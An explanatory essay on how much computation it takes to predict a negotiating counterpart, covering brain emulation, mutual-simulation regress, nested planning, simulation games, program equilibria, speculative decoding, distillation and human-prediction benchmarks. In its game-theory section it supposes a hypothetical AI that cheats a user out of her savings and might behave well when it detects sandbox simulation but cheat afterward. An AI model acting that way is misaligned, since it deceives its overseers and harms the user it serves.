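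Wang and Aimone estimate that the Fudan run used hardware with about a tenth of the capacity of an exascale machine, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and simulated about a tenth of the brain's synapses. If the simulation's speed scaled in proportion to its hardware, running it in real time would take a capacity of around 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, even with simplified neurons and missing synapses. The arithmetic for the point neurons comes to at most a few times 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Wang and Aimone identify communication between synapses as the main difficulty, and credit Lu and colleagues with reducing it by sending messages between groups of GPUs through designated bridges.

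The Fudan model had as many neurons as a human brain, but it wasn't a copy of any particular person's brain. Lu and colleagues estimated the connections from brain scans made up of three-millimetre cubes, each containing a great many neurons. They then adjusted the model to reproduce recorded brain activity. After they trained it to predict people's emotional ratings of pictures, its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.655, which accounts for about 43 percent of the variation. That is useful information about a person, but it falls far short of reproducing a negotiator's answer to a particular message.

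### Twenty thousand human replies

Suppose the buyer again tests 1,000 messages twenty times each, and a human negotiator would think for ten minutes about each one. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the calculation is:

20,000 × 600 seconds = 1.2 × 10⁷ seconds of thought

1.2 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

This is a thousand times as much computation as the language-model version took. One chip doing 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second would need about 460 days. Across Carlsmith's main range of estimates for the brain, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the same chip would need from five days to 127 years.

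The central figure is a small amount of computing for a large developer. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's whole fleet of chips for running models could do it in under two minutes. At the earlier price of ten dollars for an hour of brain-equivalent computing, it would cost about $33,000. To recover that on a million-dollar steel order, the buyer would need to lower the price by more than 3 percent, compared with the 0.04 percent needed to cover the cost of the language-model rollouts. The buyer would still learn only how a generic human-level negotiator responds.

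For a brain emulation at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the same rollouts take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One chip would need nearly 13,000 years to do that arithmetic, and OpenAI's whole fleet would need twelve days. But if the emulation runs on a fixed clock, moving the data takes far longer than the arithmetic. A fleet of 480,000 H100s could read about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ bytes per second, so a single emulation using the whole fleet would run 7 to 21 times slower than real time. The full set of rollouts would take about two and a half to eight years.

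If event-driven software cut the arithmetic a hundredfold and removed the reading problem, the arithmetic would take about three hours, but the fleet's memory would still hold only 13 to 38 brains at once. Running at the speed of a real brain, the 20,000 rollouts would take four to eleven days. Each rollout of a brain needs its own copy of everything that changes as the brain thinks, whereas language-model rollouts can share one set of parameters.

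### Mapping the brain to be copied

All of that assumes the buyer already has detailed data on the negotiator's brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary from the same research team, concludes that the main barrier to better emulations is a lack of experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. An emulation needs a map of which neurons connect to which, called a connectome, and enough information about each neuron and synapse to set the numbers in the equations.

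Making a connectome usually means cutting the brain into extremely thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope, and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for mapping a mouse brain. The imaging would cost $200 to $300 million, and paying people to correct the tracing another $7 to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole job could take about five years and $100 million. He expects savings from swelling the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it, from tagging neurons with distinctive proteins, and from using AI to correct the tracing.

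A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, so a human connectome would cost around $120 billion at the same price per neuron. Recent projects on zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron, which would put a human connectome at $8.6 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that finishing the imaging within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. The uncompressed images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Compression might shrink the images by a factor of 128.

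The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. Software found about 16,000 cells in it. Experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct the software's output for each neuron, and the original release included only 104 corrected cells.

A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how a brain behaves. Electron microscopy shows little about which receptors and channels a cell has, and these affect how strongly it responds. Researchers published the first connectome of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but there is still no complete emulation of the worm, which has only about 300 neurons. The best recordings capture the activity of about half of those neurons for a few minutes. A model of the whole fruit fly brain reproduced the response of its feeding circuits to sugar, as Schons describes, but most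 of the simulated brain was silent at the time.

Researchers may learn to infer more from a brain's structure. One study of the mouse cortex found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to work out such rules in small animals and then apply them to larger brains. They doubt anyone will ever record a whole human brain neuron by neuron. Schons still finds it plausible that the first human emulation will run within the next few decades.

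Even a cheap connectome would not help the steel buyer, because the methods that can resolve synapses across a whole brain require removing the brain and cutting it up. Scanners that work on living people average over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. A large developer could run a generic human-level process thousands of times if it had the software, but it could not map this negotiator's synapses while she is alive.

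## When each agent models the other

So far, the steel seller's negotiator has answered the buyer's drafts without trying to predict the buyer. Now suppose both companies use AI negotiators, each has a working copy of the other's program, and each runs that copy before doing anything else. The buyer's AI starts its copy of the seller's AI. That copy first starts a copy of the buyer's AI, which starts another copy of the seller's AI, and so on, so neither side ever sends a message.

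More computing power can't fix this. Let T_A and T_B be the number of operations that agents A and B perform before they act. If A runs B's whole computation and then does w_A operations of its own, such as comparing the result with its other options, then:

T_A ≥ T_B + w_A

If B does the same to A, then:

T_B ≥ T_A + w_B

Substituting the second line into the first gives T_A ≥ T_A + w_A + w_B. Both agents do some work of their own, so w_A and w_B are greater than zero, and no finite T_A can satisfy the inequality. A faster chip doesn't help, because T counts operations, not seconds.

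The contradiction arises only if both agents simulate each other exactly, step by step. If B uses a quick approximate model of A, T_B can be small, and A can simulate B in full. Two copies of the same program can also avoid the problem by checking that their code is identical and concluding that they will do the same thing in the same situation.

### Scriven's unpredictable chooser

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven used a similar situation to argue that some human choices are impossible to predict, even in principle. He started with self-defeating predictions. For example, an insurance agent turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects another crash, takes more care, and proves the agent wrong. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help if the driver can work it out from the same records.

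Scriven then imagined a chooser who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong. If the chooser picks at random from n options, the predictor has a 1 in n chance of being right. But the chooser can do better by working out the prediction and choosing something else.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that the chooser will pick a certain option. The chooser knows what information the predictor has and has time to draw the same conclusion before he must decide. He then picks a different option, which makes the conclusion false. The predictor's information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all.

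Expecting this and reversing the prediction doesn't help the predictor, because the chooser can work out the reversal too. An observer watching both could predict the chooser correctly, but only if the chooser isn't trying to thwart the observer as well, or doesn't know what the observer knows. Scriven noted that a chooser with n options can prove up to n − 1 predictors wrong at once.

A year later, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointed out a hidden premise in Scriven's argument. The predictor's failure is only interesting if the predictor had enough computing to finish the prediction, and the chooser needs enough to duplicate it. But the amount each needs depends on how much the other uses. Scriven had assumed that some pair of amounts would be enough for both. Lewis and Richardson called this the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to believe it.

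The premise is false for step-by-step simulation. If the predictor has p operations and the chooser has c, the predictor can finish only if p is greater than c, and the chooser only if c is greater than p. For any chooser, there could be a predictor with enough computing to simulate it, and vice versa, but it doesn't follow that both could have enough to simulate each other. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction is correct. If it runs out of time, it has to guess.

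Lewis and Richardson also considered a chooser with no limit, who puts off deciding until he has either duplicated the prediction or learned that the predictor can't finish. If the predictor is unlimited too, neither ever stops. Lewis and Richardson didn't accept that endless calculation was possible, even in principle. They compared the whole problem to an arms race, where the weapons each country needs depend on how many the other has.

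This gives the agent with more compute an advantage in mutual prediction. Suppose the seller's AI must answer within a minute, and the buyer's AI has an hour on the same kind of chip. The buyer's AI can simulate the seller's full minute of computation nearly sixty times. The seller's AI can try to simulate the buyer's, but it will run out of time and have to choose without a finished prediction. The buyer's simulation of the seller will run out of time in the same way and make the same choice, so the buyer can learn that choice in advance. The seller's best defence is to base some choices on random numbers that the buyer can't reproduce.

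### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert found a limit on mutual prediction that applies however much computing power the two sides have. He defined an "inference device" by two functions over all possible histories of the universe. The setup function gives the device's starting configuration, including its program, its data and the yes-or-no question it must answer. The conclusion function gives its answer, +1 for yes or −1 for no.

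A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers "Does it have this value?" The definition doesn't specify how the device works or how long it takes, so the device may even answer after the event.

Every device has something it can't infer, such as whether its own answer will be no. Either answer is wrong, because answering yes makes the truth no and answering no makes it yes. Wolpert pointed out that this kind of failure remains even if someone programs the correct answer into the device beforehand.

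Two devices face a similar problem. Suppose each has a lamp. The first device must turn its lamp on exactly when the second's lamp is on, and the second must turn its lamp on exactly when the first's is off. They can't both succeed, because the first task requires the lamps to match and the second requires them to differ. A device that could fully infer another would have to be able to do either task, so two devices can't fully infer each other if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other.

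Wolpert's later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), includes a related result that no two devices can "strongly infer" each other, though one may strongly infer the other. Roughly, one device strongly infers another if it can find out what the other would answer under every setup the other could have, much as one computer can run another's program on any input.

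These results concern guaranteed answers to every question, so two negotiators could each predict the other correctly in 95 out of 100 ordinary deals without contradicting them. Wolpert noted that the limits often don't matter in practice, because people usually want answers to particular questions. In the lamp example, though, exactly one device is right each time, so their success rates must add up to 100 percent. Two agents trying to outguess each other may face a similar limit.

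### Stopping after a few levels

An agent can avoid endless nesting by deciding in advance how many levels to consider. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduces a way to do this, called an interactive POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters and has to act on probabilities.

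Their example is a game with two doors. One hides a prize worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger. The player loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and one point each time they listen. The growl seems to come from the correct side 85 percent of the time. After one growl, opening the door opposite the growl is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. After two growls from the same side, the player can be 97 percent sure where the tiger is, and opening the opposite door is worth about 6.7 points.

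A second player makes this much harder. If either player opens a door, the tiger's location resets at random. Each player may hear a creak when the other opens a door, but the creaks are only 90 percent reliable. A player who has heard two growls from the left has to consider whether the other player opened a door between the growls. That depends on what the other player has heard and what the other player expects the first player to do.

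In an interactive POMDP, the agent tracks probabilities for the state of the world and for different models of the other agent. A level-0 agent treats the other's actions as random noise. A level-1 agent predicts what the other would do under each of various level-0 models. A level-2 agent does the same with level-1 models, and so on. The number of levels is called the nesting depth.

If the agent considers M models at each level, planning with l levels requires solving on the order of M^l separate POMDPs. Suppose the steel buyer has ten theories about the seller, such as that she is short of cash or that she is bluffing about another customer. For each theory, the buyer considers ten theories the seller might have about the buyer, and for each of those, ten more. Three levels produce 1,000 planning problems, and six produce a million.

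Each planning problem can be very hard to solve by itself. Even when the number of steps is fixed, no known method solves every POMDP in polynomial time. When the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every POMDP exactly. With infinitely many levels of belief, an agent can only approximate the best plan. Stopping at a fixed level avoids this problem, but the agent may then fail to predict an opponent who thinks one level further.

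Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions for Interacting with Self-Interested Agents*, describe a method whose cost grows only linearly with depth. Their "nested MDP" assumes that both agents can see the complete state of the world, so the planner does not need to consider many different private beliefs at each level. It solves one problem for each agent at each lower level and reuses the answers.

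| Nesting depth | Interactive POMDP, ten models per level | Nested MDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 problems | 2 problems |
| 2 | about 100 | 4 |
| 3 | about 1,000 | 6 |
| 6 | about 1,000,000 | 12 |

The problems in the last column are also easier. The total computation is proportional to k·h·|S|², where k is the depth, h is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, and |S| is the number of possible states of the world. This can still be a lot, because a realistic negotiation has an enormous number of possible states.

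In exchange, the method can't represent the other agent's uncertainty. In the tiger game, it would assume that the other player already knows where the tiger is and has no reason to listen. In the steel negotiation, it would assume that the seller knows the highest price the buyer would pay, so it couldn't plan a bluff. In many negotiations, the most important thing to model is what the other side doesn't know. Hoang and Low partly deal with this limitation by letting the planner itself be uncertain, but they still assume that the other agent sees everything. They proved that this assumption causes little error, at least at the lowest level of reasoning, if the other agent can observe the world accurately and its actions have predictable results. In their experiments, the method was more robust than an approximate interactive-POMDP method and planned much faster.

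### Paying to simulate

Letting only one agent simulate the other also avoids the regress. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to find out what the other will do.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If Bobble's AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it cheats, it takes $150,000, including all her savings. Without simulation, Bobble would cheat too often for Alice to trust it, so she walks away and neither gains anything.

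Bobble then shares some of the AI's code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and see whether it will cheat. The example assumes that the AI can't tell it is being simulated, or can't act on that knowledge. Otherwise it could behave well in the sandbox and cheat afterward.

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would never cheat. But then she could save $7,000 by not simulating, which would tempt Bobble to cheat again. The two sides can settle into an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behavior alone. Let d be the probability that Bobble cheats. In thousands of dollars, Alice's average payoffs are:

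trust without simulating: 25(1 − d) − 100d

simulate, and trust only if the AI will cooperate: 25(1 − d) − 7

Alice's expected gains from trusting blindly and from simulating are equal when d, the probability that Bobble cheats, is 7 percent. Bobble gets $25,000 if it cooperates. If it cheats, it gets $150,000 when Alice trusts it blindly and nothing when she simulates. Cheating and cooperating are therefore equally good for Bobble if Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

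Kovařík and colleagues showed that Alice simulates five times out of six in this equilibrium at any price between zero and $20,000. The price instead affects how often Bobble cheats, which is 1 percent of the time for every $1,000 that simulation costs. Above $20,000, Alice never simulates, because the information is worth at most $20,000 to her. It is worth that much when Bobble cheats 20 percent of the time, because it then spares her a one-in-five chance of losing $100,000. Even when simulation is cheap, there is another equilibrium in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away without simulating.

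Being able to simulate can also hurt the player who does it. In one of their games, the first player chooses U or D and the second chooses L or R. The payoffs, with the first player's listed first, are:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the second player always does better with L, so the first player chooses D and gets 2, while the second gets 1. If the first player can simulate the second for free, the second can credibly commit to R, knowing that the first will see this and respond with U. In this new equilibrium, the first player gets only 1 and the second gets 2.

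In a purely competitive game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the player who simulates the other can benefit from the simulation. In some other games, simulation hurts both players, because they can cooperate only if the simulated player can keep something private.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) extends this work to players that can make random choices a simulation doesn't reveal. Suppose Alice can learn from the simulation only that Bobble's AI will cheat with probability d. She still gains on average from trusting it if d is below 20 percent, so Bobble can set d just under 20 percent and leave her with almost no gain from the deal. Simulating the AI would cost her $7,000, which is more than that gain, so she doesn't simulate.

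### Ending the regress at random

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Caspar Oesterheld showed how two programs can simulate each other and still finish. The programs play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing.

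An earlier solution was to submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This works, but if two people write slightly different versions, the programs will defect against each other even though they are meant to do the same thing. Another solution is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. But it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

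Oesterheld's program, called an ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with a small probability, ε. The rest of the time, it runs the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every one has probability ε of stopping. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program before it copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

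On average, the chain contains 1/ε programs, including the first. With ε = 0.05, that is 20 programs, and only about one chain in 170 has more than 100. This doesn't violate the earlier inequalities because the programs sometimes act without simulating anything. Each simulation also makes its own random choices, so it shows how the other program tends to behave without reproducing that program's exact run.

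A smaller ε takes more computation but gives better protection. When ε is 0.05, a program that always defects can exploit the ε-grounded program 5 percent of the time. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers that rate to 1 percent but lengthens the average chain to 100 programs.

The simple version fails with three players because each program has two others to simulate. At ε = 0.05, every simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the tenth level alone has about 600 simulations, and the number keeps growing with each level. Simulating only one randomly chosen player doesn't always work either. When another player defects, a program may not be able to tell whether that player defected first or was punishing someone else.

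*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program reads the list until it reaches a number below ε. If that is the first number, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the players, including itself, with some numbers removed from the start of the list. The simulated programs have fewer numbers to read before they must stop, so the nesting always ends.

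However, a process that always ends can still take too much computation. With three players, following every call from scratch takes 4^T program runs, where T is how many numbers a program reads before reaching the one that stops it. At ε = 0.05, T averages 19, and 4¹⁹ is about 275 billion. But many of these calls are identical. Because the programs share their random numbers, a planner could store and reuse each result, which reduces the total to 57 simulated runs. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, programs of this kind can't achieve every cooperative outcome possible with programs that compare each other's code.

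In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied a joint version in which the agents together watch a simulation of their own encounter, and the simulated agents may be watching another simulation. They showed that this is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly with no known end. Repeated games can sustain cooperation, but also outcomes that are worse for everyone than the outcome of a single game. The researchers expected joint simulation to help in practice, because agents would probably have to agree to it and would refuse if they expected to lose.

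### How much depth helps

Deep nesting is only worth computing if the other agent also thinks deeply. Experiments suggest that people usually don't. In a guessing game the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran in the 1990s, each player picked a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won. Someone who expects random guesses, with an average of 50, should pick 33. Someone who expects everyone else to pick 33 should pick 22, and so on down towards zero.

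Nagel's players picked about 37 on average in the first round, so the winning number was around 24. A player who reasoned two steps ahead would have done well, but one who reasoned six steps ahead would have picked 4 and lost. In 2004, the economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong found that an average of about 1.5 steps fitted people's choices in many games. Their model inspired Hoang and Low's nested method, which also assumes that the other agent may reason at any of several lower levels.

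Computer simulations show similar limits. Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij had artificial agents compete in four games, including variants of rock-paper-scissors. Some agents modelled their opponents' goals and beliefs, and others also modelled their opponents' models of them. Agents with one or two levels of modelling clearly beat those with fewer. A third level gave only a small further advantage.

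The same researchers later tested agents in a negotiation game where neither side knew what the other wanted. One level helped only a little, but two levels helped a great deal, because an agent could then consider what its offers would reveal to the other side. People who played against these agents also reasoned at two levels if the agent did.

These were small games, and an AI negotiator might think more deeply than the people or programs in them. But two levels are probably enough against a human steel seller. With ten models per level, a third level would add about 900 planning problems to the first 100.

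## Predicting an agent without running it

A buyer without enough computing power to run the seller's negotiator thousands of times can try to predict its behavior with less computation. The buyer can simulate only the parts of the negotiator's thinking that affect the answer, or fit a smaller model to its past behavior. The buyer can also infer the negotiator's goals and work out what a sensible person would do to achieve them. Researchers have measured the computation saved and the errors made by some of these methods, mostly in language models.

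### Leaving out detail

A process with no shortcut to its exact state may still have a shortcut to a rougher description of that state. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such shortcuts in the 256 simplest cellular automata, which include Rule 30 and Rule 90. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with one coarse cell, and searched for a new rule that would update the coarse cells correctly.

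A coarse rule exists only if blocks that look the same after the grouping always lead to results that look the same. Checking this for blocks of N cells means running the original rule for N steps on every possible pattern of three neighbouring blocks. If there are no conflicts, one step of the coarse rule replaces N steps of the original, on a row with 1/N as many cells.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and treated each group as one coarse cell, which was black only if all three cells were black. The coarse cells then follow Rule 128, in which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. We can predict Rule 128 without running it, because a cell is black after t steps exactly when that cell and the t cells on each side of it all started black.

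This prediction is never wrong, but it is usually uninformative. If half the cells start black at random, only one block in 512 is completely black after three steps of Rule 146, and about one in 33,000 after six. So the coarse rule almost always predicts "not all black", while the individual cells keep changing.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. One of these is Rule 110, which can carry out any computation and is therefore irreducible. But the simplest coarse version of Rule 110 only tracks whether a block contains a certain five-cell pattern, and the rule never produces that pattern, so no block contains it after the first step. The 16 rules for which they found no coarse version include Rule 30. They didn't know whether a larger search would have succeeded. The search grows quickly with block size, since there are 256 ways to colour the possible three-cell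 blocks black or white, and more than four billion for five-cell blocks.

They also built an automaton whose cells each hold a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128, and neither affects the other, so anyone who only needs to predict the digits can ignore the letters. Likewise, the steel buyer can ignore the negotiator's market analysis if she will accept any price above $700 a ton whatever the analysis shows. But the buyer doesn't know in advance which parts of her thinking don't matter, and usually has to learn that from her behavior.

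### A small model that guesses a large one

Speculative decoding makes a large language model generate text faster. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so the chip fetches the large model's parameters once for several tokens instead of once for each.

Suppose the large model would write "yes" next with a probability of 60 percent and "no" with 40 percent, while the small model gives "yes" 80 percent and "no" 20 percent. If the small model proposes "no", the software always accepts it, because the small model proposes "no" less often than the large model would write it. If the small model proposes "yes", the software accepts it three times out of four. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the general rule:

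chance of acceptance = min(1, p/d)

Here p is the large model's probability for the proposed token and d is the small model's. After a rejection, the software discards the remaining guesses and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did. In this example, the replacement is always "no". The final output is "yes" 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent of the time, the same as if the large model had generated it alone.

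The software accepts 80 percent of the guesses in this example. The acceptance rate equals one minus the total variation distance between the two models' probabilities, a standard result that *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) restates. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. The acceptance rate therefore directly measures how well the small model predicts the large one.

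Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to draft tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. On 100 competition mathematics problems, the acceptance rate for drafted tokens was about 92 percent. The small model does roughly a fifth as much arithmetic per token as the large one.

Other pairs match less well. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) paired a 1.1-billion-parameter draft model with a different 7-billion-parameter model and measured a match rate of 54 percent overall, with 57 percent in chat and 52 percent in mathematics. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because Abdellatif also scored the draft model's second and third choices.

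A draft model predicts a large model's output better when it is trained on text the large model wrote. In *AngelSpec* (2026), this training raised the chance that the first guess was accepted only from 80 to 81 percent, but it raised the chance that three guesses in a row were accepted from 27 to 52 percent.

Speculative decoding saves time but not arithmetic, because the large model still processes every token it keeps, as well as the ones it rejects. In Meng's setup, the small model generated five draft tokens per pass, and each pass added about five tokens to the output. Together, the two models did around 40 percent more arithmetic than the large model would have done alone.

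To save arithmetic, the buyer has to use the small model's text without checking it. At an acceptance rate of 92 percent, the two models would first disagree after eleven or twelve tokens on average, if each guess has the same chance of being accepted. Over a 2,000-token reply, their wording would almost certainly differ. They could still arrive at the same price, but acceptance rates don't show how often that happens, because they measure agreement on tokens, not decisions.

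### What the small model costs to train

A developer can train a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher) by distillation. The student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, whereas ordinary training teaches a model to predict the token that came next in a text.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured what this costs with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They started from a formula for ordinary training:

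L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain however large the model was, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. More parameters and more text both reduce the error, with diminishing returns. For a distilled student, the error also depends on the teacher's error. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's error.

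Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. A buyer with a working copy of the seller's AI meets the second condition, because that copy can serve as the teacher.

They also found that improving the teacher can make the student worse. As the teacher improved, its probabilities moved further from the student's in every case, and the student eventually stopped benefiting. A small model of fixed size may therefore get worse at imitating other agents as those agents become more capable.

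Suppose the buyer trains a student with a billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, and the teacher is the AI negotiator from the earlier example, which takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token:

student: 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

teacher: 3 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

Almost all the computation goes into running the teacher over the training text. The total would be enough for about 500 decisions with 20,000 full rollouts each. After that, each token from the student takes 150 times less computation, so the buyer saves computation overall from roughly the 515th decision. Adapting an existing small model to steel negotiations should take much less training.

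### Predicting populations

Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text by and about people, so a buyer can ask one how human sellers tend to respond. The buyer can do this even though a human negotiator has no parameters to copy and no token probabilities to learn from.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 language models could predict people's answers to multiple-choice questions. It combined 20 datasets covering opinions, personality, moral dilemmas and economic choices, and asked each model to predict what share of people chose each option.

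A score of 100 means that the predicted shares match the real ones, and a score of zero means that the model did no better than giving every option the same share. If 80 percent of people would divert a runaway train to save lives and 20 percent would do nothing, an even split is off by 30 percentage points. The prediction of a model that scores 40 would typically be off by 40 percent less, or 18 points, for instance if it predicted that 62 percent would divert the train.

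On SimBench, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most models scored under 20, and ten scored below zero. The baseline, an even split, is also easy to beat. A buyer with records of a hundred past negotiations could use the average response as a prediction, and SimBench doesn't show whether a language model would improve on that.

Larger models did better in every family that Hu and colleagues tested, and the score rose by about the same amount each time the number of parameters was multiplied by a given factor. Longer reasoning made almost no difference:

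| Model | Score with little or no reasoning | Score with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| o4-mini | 27.8 | 29.0 |

Hu and colleagues suggested that step-by-step reasoning makes the models too rational to predict people who answer by habit and rough judgment. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and scores rose with model size, which suggests that newer ones would score higher. Going by the table, the steel buyer's prediction of the negotiator may not improve at all if the model thinks for ten times as long.

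The models were better at predicting what people say they believe than what they choose to do. They also did worse with narrower groups. When Hu and colleagues asked about people with a particular level of religious practice instead of the general population, scores fell by about ten points on average, compared with less than two for gender and age groups.

Centaur is a language model trained to predict human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and ten million choices. They then tested how well it predicted each choice made by participants who weren't in the training data, given the instructions and the person's earlier choices in the same experiment.

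Centaur gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 64 percent, compared with about 56 percent for the original Llama model and about 57 percent for the psychological models that researchers had designed for the individual experiments. One model achieved this improvement across very different tasks. On SimBench's less familiar questions, though, Centaur scored only 8.5, while the same Llama model with ordinary training to follow instructions scored 16.6.

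### Predicting one person

A model can predict a population's overall behavior perfectly and still often be wrong about individual members. If 70 percent of steel sellers accept a certain offer and the buyer knows nothing else about them, the buyer's best prediction for every seller is "accept", which will be wrong for 30 percent of them. This doesn't matter much to a firm that sends the same offer to ten thousand sellers, but a buyer dealing with only one needs to know whether that seller will accept.

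Some researchers have tried to build "digital twins", language models that answer as particular people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model. The model then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person.

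The twins gave the same survey answer as the real person about 69 percent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81 percent of their own answers, so the twins were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves. Models given only a person's age, sex, race and political views reached 71 percent on that relative measure. In games played for money, the interview-based twins had no clear advantage over these models.

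Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test, using 19 new studies and digital twins built from people's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The twins' answers were about 75 percent accurate, but models given only demographic facts were just as accurate. The twins better captured how people differ from one another, but the correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation.

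Participants in these studies mostly gave opinions, judgments and hypothetical choices. None of the studies tested whether a twin can predict how a professional will answer a particular message when her firm's money is at stake. The evidence suggests that an hour or two of information about someone helps, but that most of the answers a twin gets right are ones any similar person would have given.

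### Goals, patterns and small simulations

A buyer who knows what the negotiator wants may not need data on her past behavior. If her firm can sell the same steel elsewhere for $690 a ton, she will probably refuse $680 and might settle for $700. That prediction takes almost no computation, but it assumes that the buyer knows the negotiator's alternatives and that the negotiator is competent enough to pursue her own interests.

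*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) describes a forecaster who used this kind of reasoning in 2014 to judge whether Saudi Arabia would support cuts in oil production. The forecaster considered the kingdom's large cash reserves, its need for revenue to keep the public loyal, and the chance that its rulers thought cuts would be futile, then estimated an 80 percent probability that it would not support them. The Saudis did not support the cuts, which shocked many experts.

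Mistakes about goals lead to mistakes in prediction. Sotala also describes an economist who predicted that when Poland moved to a market economy, the government would shut down unproductive industries and unemployment would rise from under 1 percent to perhaps 10 percent. Unemployment rose more slowly, probably because the government was less ruthless than it had said it would be.

Sotala argued that expertise combines pattern recognition with mental simulation. A firefighter who recognises an ordinary garage fire knows what to do without comparing options. In an unfamiliar situation, such as a person trapped in an awkward position, the firefighter imagines attaching a harness in different places and how each placement would affect the person's body. The simulation can be small because experience with earlier rescues determines which details it includes. The psychologist Gary Klein found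 that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps.

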